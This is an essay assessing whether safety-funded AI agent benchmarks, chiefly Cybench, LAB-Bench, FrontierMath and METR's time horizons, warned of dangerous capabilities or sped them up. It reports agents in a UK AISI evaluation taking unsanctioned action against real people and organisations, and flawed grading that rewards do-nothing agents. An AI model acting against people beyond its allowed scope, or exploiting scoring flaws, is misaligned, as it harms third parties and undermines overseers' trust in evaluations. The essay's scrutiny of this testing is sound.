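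Judging by its acknowledgements, CORE-Bench would almost certainly have existed without safety funders. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024), which covers AI research tasks, is a better example of a test that depended on them. Its acknowledgements credit Open Philanthropy with funding "which made this research possible". Authors often thank funders in such terms, but a small project outside the large laboratories had few other places to apply.

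More recently, the Princeton group has moved from testing whether agents can reproduce research to testing whether they can do it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write research papers. The researchers who wrote the original human papers then reviewed them. This work is closer to the grant's stated subject than CORE-Bench is. Developers would also find it hard to optimize for, because an expert who already knows the problem has to judge each result.

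### Epoch AI, FrontierMath and Mechanize

Epoch AI has been connected with safety funders for longer than any of the university groups, because Open Philanthropy was one of its main supporters before it built benchmarks. When its best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, appeared in late 2024, a model only had to give the right final answer to each mathematics problem, so FrontierMath was not an agent benchmark at that point.

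OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of AI and mathematics, reports that OpenAI also had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, and that this became public only after OpenAI announced a striking score for its model o3. Epoch AI kept back 50 problems for independent testing. The two organisations then said publicly that they had verbally agreed that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

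Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it complied with that agreement, though nobody has shown that it did not. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could use FrontierMath as a target by running each new version of a model on them and keeping the changes that help. Its rivals had no such access, so their scores are better evidence of general progress.

OpenAI had reported about 25% for o3. In September 2025 Epoch AI's own results put GPT-5 first, at 24.83%, and o3 fifth, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). OpenAI had used far more computing power per problem and may have used a different selection of problems, so the gap between the two o3 results does not prove that OpenAI tuned o3 to the test.

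Agents were later tested on FrontierMath. Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 problems on the scale of short research projects, and described some of them as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". In May 2026 *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a system of agents had solved 23 of 48 problems from this tier (48%), with no time limit. Epoch AI entered the problems itself so that the system's developers never saw them.

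FrontierMath would have had a paying customer even without safety funders, so their grants did not determine whether a test of this kind existed. The funders had supported the organisation that built it, including its staff and its reputation for independence. A developer then hired that organisation to make a private benchmark. The rules of Open Philanthropy's request for benchmark proposals covered what a grant could pay for, not a grantee's work for other customers.

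Safety money may also train people who go on to speed up agents. In the clearest example, three former Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company called Mechanize in April 2025. It builds simulated workplaces and automatically scored tasks on which AI developers can train agents, and its founders openly aim to automate all work. Mechanize did not depend on a funded benchmark. It is hard to tell whether the safety money made a difference, because the founders might have learned the same skills at an AI company and started sooner.

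A developer that wants to train agents on office work can now buy environments made for that purpose from companies such as Mechanize. These are available in far greater numbers than TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks, so the developer has less need of a public benchmark. Whatever help TheAgentCompany gave developers was probably greatest in the few months before such companies appeared.

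## Whether the results worked as a warning

Open Philanthropy accepted some risk of acceleration in return for early warning. Cybench and LAB-Bench are good cases for checking whether the warning came and whether anybody acted on it. Open Philanthropy funded both through its 2023 request for proposals, and within months a US government agency was running them on models before their public release.

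### Cybench and LAB-Bench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests hacking skill with 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams race to find a secret string hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The agent receives a short description, some files and a Linux command line, and a program checks whether it has found the string. Each task also has a version split into smaller questions, so an agent that doesn't find the string can still earn partial credit, as Open Philanthropy had wanted.

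The researchers measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without help, the best four of the eight models tested, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, solved no task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. That left a lot of room for scores to rise, which an early-warning test needs.

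The paper appeared in August 2024, one month after the recorded date of Open Philanthropy's $2.9 million grant to Stanford. Much of the work therefore probably came before the grant.

LAB-Bench, from the non-profit FutureHouse, tests practical skills in biology, such as reading figures and tables, handling DNA sequences and finding faults in laboratory protocols. It has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. It is not strictly an agent benchmark, although testers can give the model tools. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024), the paper that introduced it, states that FutureHouse's goal was to automate scientific research and that the questions should help measure progress towards it. Open Philanthropy wanted the same scores to serve as a warning.

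### Government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and its British counterpart UK AISI tested two models before release: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1. The funder has credited both institutes with using Cybench and LAB-Bench, but according to the joint report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), only US AISI ran them. UK AISI had 47 cyber tasks of its own, 32 of them private, and did not publish its biology findings, so the only published biology result came from LAB-Bench.

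US AISI used five of the eight LAB-Bench categories. For the questions on DNA sequences and cloning, it gave the models a programming tool with biology software, because the human experts had also been allowed tools. Sonnet did about as well as the experts on tables and significantly worse on figures, protocols and cloning. On sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it had the software, which any real user could install, and significantly worse when it didn't.

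The institutes cautioned that multiple-choice tests are most useful when a model falls far short of experts. Once it reaches their level, they wrote, other methods are needed, such as trials in which people do laboratory work with and without AI help. They had also tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. A high LAB-Bench score was therefore poor evidence that a model was dangerous, though a low one could be reassuring.

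The American and British tests gave different impressions of o1's cyber skills. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts. The o1 figures come from the joint report (NIST, 2024).

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 public tasks (US AISI) | 32.5% | 45% |
| UK AISI tasks rated for a technical non-expert | 90% | 79% |
| UK AISI tasks rated for a cybersecurity apprentice | 36% | 46% |

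o1 looked better than the comparison models on Cybench but not on UK AISI's tasks, where the best comparison model in the December round matched its 46% at apprentice level. Results for individual tasks suggest this is because o1's gain, though real, came largely from cryptography. On Cybench, it solved every task that any of the four comparison models solved, plus three that none of them solved, all three in that field. With only 40 tasks, the standard error on o1's Cybench score was eight percentage points, so the overall score was not enough on its own to establish an improvement.

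The tests also showed how easily a weak set-up can lead people to underestimate a model, in this case one that was already on sale. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, o1-preview had solved nothing that took humans longer than 11 minutes. When US AISI gave it ten attempts at each task and up to 100 steps per attempt, it solved a 20-minute task eight times and a 75-minute task once.

The results reached people who could act on them. Anthropic saw the initial findings before it released Sonnet. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the agents' attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. The public did not see the Sonnet report until 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. The institutes left the release decision to Anthropic and told readers of the report not to treat the results as an indication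 of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

### From 45% to 100%

Cybench scores kept rising, and Anthropic's models reached the top in early 2026. The table gives the average success rate on a single attempt, which is lower than the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Model | Date | Tasks used | Average success per attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 40 | 26.5% | US AISI and UK AISI |
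| o1 | December 2024 | 40 | 34.5% | NIST |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 35 | 89% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 | 100% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 35 | 100% | Anthropic |

Anthropic ran only 35 of the tasks, for technical reasons, and used a different set-up, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the rise is too large for these differences to explain. The test remained useful for about eighteen months, even though its hardest task had taken the best human team a full day.

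Cybench showed the trend, as its funder wanted. Throughout 2025 anyone could see from its scores that agents were getting better at hacking, months before Anthropic first held back a model because of its hacking skills, in April 2026. But the scores stopped being informative when decisions became urgent. In the system card for Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" and said it was reconsidering whether to report such competitions at all.

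Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100% on Cybench, but they perform very differently on harder tests. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known weaknesses in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%. The gap was much wider when Anthropic asked them to turn faults in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably in a restricted test version of the browser.

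Saturation misled outsiders as well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains why some observers thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Some had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had compared the finished version with GPT-5.5 on nearly saturated benchmarks, where both models scored near the maximum. The finished version, a restricted model, was much better at developing attacks, but a reader of those scores would have concluded that it was no more dangerous than GPT-5.5.

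LAB-Bench lost its value for early warning sooner, since Sonnet had caught up with human experts on parts of it about three months after publication. FutureHouse, which made the benchmark, then trained models on it. *Aviary* describes FutureHouse's training environments, which give a language model the same tools as human researchers. With these environments, several learning methods and modest computing budgets, FutureHouse got openly available models to beat human scores on two more LAB-Bench tasks, one of them searching the scientific literature.

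This is the clearest known case of a benchmark from the 2023 request becoming a training target, and the grantee itself used it that way. The models were small and open, so the work does not show that LAB-Bench improved the leading ones. The training also required human-made tools and environments that the benchmark did not supply. But the grant helped an agent builder measure and improve its agents, as critics had predicted.

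A successor, *LABBench2* (2026), replaces multiple choice with open answers and requires the model to find or open the files it needs. Scores are 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original, depending on the model. This leaves room to measure further progress for some time. The drop also suggests that part of the old score came from having the right answer among the options.

By then Anthropic was also using LAB-Bench differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 puts the benchmark's questions about scientific figures in the chapter on general capabilities, among tests of how well the model reads images. The chapter on biological weapons relies instead on virology tasks, trials with human participants and attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help.

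Coefficient Giving, the funder, had seen some of these limits early. It noted in its 2025 request that Cybench measured only a precursor to catastrophic cyber abilities and did not test whether an agent could find the rarest and most valuable kind of unknown flaw.

### METR's time horizon

METR's graph of time horizons has probably reached more people than any single benchmark. To compute a model's horizon, METR asks skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

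*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *b* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human hours, not how long the agent itself works.

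Measuring every model on one scale of human time avoids the ceiling of any particular test for a while, and non-specialists can understand the scale. The method still needs tasks that the best agents often fail. If a model succeeds on most of the longest ones, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than any METR has tested. That had happened by May 2026, when METR estimated an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

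None of the traced grants under the 2023 request went to METR, so that programme did not produce the graph. The graph still shows whether a well-made public measure reaches governments or investors first, and METR's work has clearly reached both.

UK AISI drew on METR's work before the graph existed. US AISI and UK AISI report that UK AISI adapted just over half of its agent task families for the Sonnet test from METR's. It also took most of its estimates of human time from METR's trials, which ran from 5 minutes to 20 hours. In 2026 UK AISI used time horizons to estimate how fast agents were improving. On the investment side, the clearest evidence is still that Sequoia's partners cited METR's doubling time.

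The two kinds of use are not equally well documented. Governments used METR's method, and officials had better tests because METR had done the slow work of timing people. Nobody has traced a particular investment or government decision to the graph.

### What the decisions of 2026 rested on

Anthropic sorts its precautions into AI Safety Levels, and its policy ties some levels to measured capabilities. When it released Opus 4.6 under level 3 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model had reached the next threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. Its automated tests were meant to make that judgment easy, because a model that scored below a set mark could not be near the threshold.

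Opus 4.6 roughly reached the thresholds, so the tests could no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could replace a junior researcher with the scaffolds available then or soon, though some thought it might with a sufficiently powerful scaffold. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance.

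In this case, a kind of warning had worked. Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report meeting the stricter standard for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on such subjective judgements. It prepared the report but still released the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was correct but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and not on track to get the right answer for a later model.

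*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical reading of the same system card, points out that Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber abilities at any level. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's current cyber benchmarks, and described its mitigations and monitoring. Cybench had been providing a signal for more than a year, but no written commitment depended on its results.

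Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause when it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. That matters for the case for benchmarks because pausing was the strongest response promised in any if-then commitment, and better tests cannot make up for a weaker promise. Anthropic kept other precautions and imposed new ones within weeks, so the change does not prove that companies ignore test results.

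One of those was about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and made available only to selected organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic feared attacks on the software behind banking, medical care, energy and transport. The company wanted developers and governments to find and fix flaws before such models spread.

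Anthropic's evidence was mostly about real software and simulated networks. Outside testers tried an early version of the model on private "cyber ranges", which imitate an organisation's computers and their usual weaknesses. It was the first model to complete one from start to finish, an attack estimated to take an expert at least ten hours. It failed on another range, which simulated industrial control equipment. The testers concluded that it could autonomously attack at least small company networks with weak defences, and noted that the ranges lacked active defenders.

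UK AISI ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports continued progress on capture-the-flag tasks and a significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. AISI had been building harder tests since 2023 to keep up with the models. The most informative tests in April 2026 were therefore private ones that governments and companies had paid for, and the funded public benchmark played almost no part.

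The record does not show that Cybench helped people learn what to build next. A defender could plausibly argue that it did, since officials had used it for over a year and knew its faults, but UK AISI was writing private tasks before Cybench existed.

The later Anthropic releases followed a similar pattern. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) argued in May that the model was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, and so added little risk given its safeguards. The company ran cyber benchmarks, but its main argument compared the two models. In June, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of its powerful capabilities. Fable 5 came with more safeguards, including one that hands requests about developing leading language models over to an Opus model. That safeguard is a precaution against speeding up AI research, which is the danger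 critics have in mind.

In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. OpenAI defines that level in its own Preparedness Framework and decides when a model has reached it. Cybench is unlikely to have determined the classification. Seven months earlier, a competitor's model had solved every Cybench task its developer ran, so a perfect score could no longer distinguish a Critical model from one below that level.

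Real incidents provide warnings that do not depend on any score. During what it called a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident and said it was taking action. No benchmark designer had set out to measure that behaviour. AISI found it by running agents on hard tasks and watching what they did. This supports testing agents, but not particularly publishing the tasks and scores.

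### When the test is wrong

A benchmark result is a reliable warning only if the scoring program is accurate. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who led two of the hacking benchmarks that Open Philanthropy funded, is also a sharp critic of agent benchmarks in general. In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025), he gives the example of TAU-bench, which simulates customer service. In one task, a customer asks an agent to cancel and refund a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to check the ticket and refuse. An agent that does nothing also leaves the ticket uncancelled, so the scoring program marks it correct.

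According to the published summary of Kang's talk, an agent that does nothing beats OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench. In the talk itself, Kang named o4-mini-high instead. In both versions the do-nothing agent scored above zero, which readers could not have guessed from the published results.

Kang also examined KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for the chips that run AI. People have cited it as evidence that agents can do AI research on their own. Sakana AI, a start-up, had claimed superhuman results, but Kang found that 31% of the Sakana code that KernelBench had marked correct was wrong.

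Errors like these exaggerate agents' ability, so they cause false alarms. They can also do lasting damage to the programme's efforts to persuade doubters, because a sceptic who has seen an agent that does nothing outscore a real one has good reason to dismiss the next alarming graph.

Errors that lower scores are more dangerous, because they hide an ability that exists. Anthropic found that its grading on Cybench had marked successful attempts as failures, and it corrected the scores it had published for earlier models. US AISI also repaired faulty tasks before it used Cybench. UK AISI found that problems with the programming tool it gave the agent were lowering its scores, which rose after two of the problems were fixed. In each case the testers caught the mistake by reading what the agents had done, which takes far longer than collecting scores.

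Not every error matters for a warning. Kang's team found that correcting the mistakes in SWE-bench Verified changes about 24% of the rankings on its leaderboard. That is a serious matter for companies that advertise their place in the table. Somebody watching for danger mainly needs to know what the best agents can do, and small changes in rank hardly affect that. (OpenAI's later audit of the same benchmark found faults that did affect the top scores.)

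### Publishing pooled results

Evaluators can also pool their results, as ARC Evals did in 2023, so that no company can boast about its own score.

NIST's results for o1 show how this would work. US AISI gave 40 Cybench tasks to o1 and four other models, ten times each, and published a separate score for every model on every task. Counted by the number of models that ever solved a task, the same data look like this:

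| Models that solved the task at least once | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All five | 11 |
| Four | 1 |
| Three | 2 |
| Two | 1 |
| One | 3 |
| None | 22 |

This table shows that existing models could together solve 18 of the 40 tasks, or 45%. That is also o1's own score, because o1 had solved every task that the others had. Combining the models' results therefore loses no information about how capable AI had become. But OpenAI could not have used the table to claim the lead, and Anthropic would not have learned from it how far behind it was.

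Pooling does hide the scores of individual models. The tests took place because two models were about to come out, and a decision about either one requires its own score. Customers, insurers and regulators may also want to know which company's agent is risky. An evaluator could send the individual scores to the developer and the government and publish only the pooled table, but outsiders would then find its claims harder to check.

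The larger problem is that evaluators do not control most of the scores. Cybench's code and tasks are public, so Anthropic could run it and publish the results in its system cards, next to those of its earlier models. Pooling works when the tasks are private and only the evaluator can run them. It would then have little downside and would remove one of the routes to acceleration. UK AISI's ranges fit those conditions better than anything funded through the 2023 request.

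### The sceptics

Some critics doubt that benchmark results influence people with the power to act. Michael Dickens, who writes on AI risk, says that when a benchmark reveals a new danger, people in AI safety usually raise concerns and those with power carry on as before. He suspects that politicians respond more to abilities that anyone can see, such as writing good code. Others who share his doubts think that only an obvious jump in ability or a frightening incident would cause alarm.

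The events of 2024 to 2026 partly support his complaint. Cybench scores rose for more than a year without affecting any known decision. But people with power did use test results. American security agencies studied agents' attempts, and Anthropic withheld a commercially valuable model from general sale, citing what it had done in tests. The results that seem to have mattered came from private simulations and real software, so his complaint applies more to public benchmarks than to testing in general.

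Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, asked who was supposed to use the results of tests of AI research and programming. He could not see what legislators would do with a score, but someone building an AI to do research would clearly benefit from knowing where it fell short.

The replies he received were mostly about politics. Many policymakers doubt that AI will be a big deal and would favour strict rules if they thought otherwise. An if-then rule is easier for them to accept now, and it lets worried experts build a record of correct predictions. One person suggested asking politicians which result would change their minds. Another answered that politicians are bad at predicting this.

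Those replies assume that somebody will write the rule, but Soares had doubted that any plan to do so existed. Anthropic's policy in early 2026 had a threshold for AI research, and the company's tests prompted an extra report when the model came close to it. The policy had no threshold for hacking, although cyber scores were rising fastest towards their limit. So Steiner's question had a partial answer for AI research, which he had asked about, and a worse one for hacking, where most people would have expected tests to be useful.

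Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, went further in an interview, comparing researchers who build evaluations to the cancer scientists whom cigarette companies used to spread confusion about whether smoking was harmful. His point is that a company can cite continuing research as a reason to delay, and that the researchers lend the company credibility whatever they intend. One reply was that the comparison is too strong, because the evidence on smoking was far stronger than any evidence so far on catastrophic risk from AI.

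The comparison with tobacco companies fits the record only in part. When Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out a higher level of risk, the company relied on a survey of its own employees and released the model, and an outside reader could mistake the length of the system card for proof of safety. But tobacco companies denied what their research showed. Anthropic itself published a statement that its benchmarks no longer tracked progress and that the next thresholds were becoming harder to rule out, and its critics drew much of their case against the release from that document.
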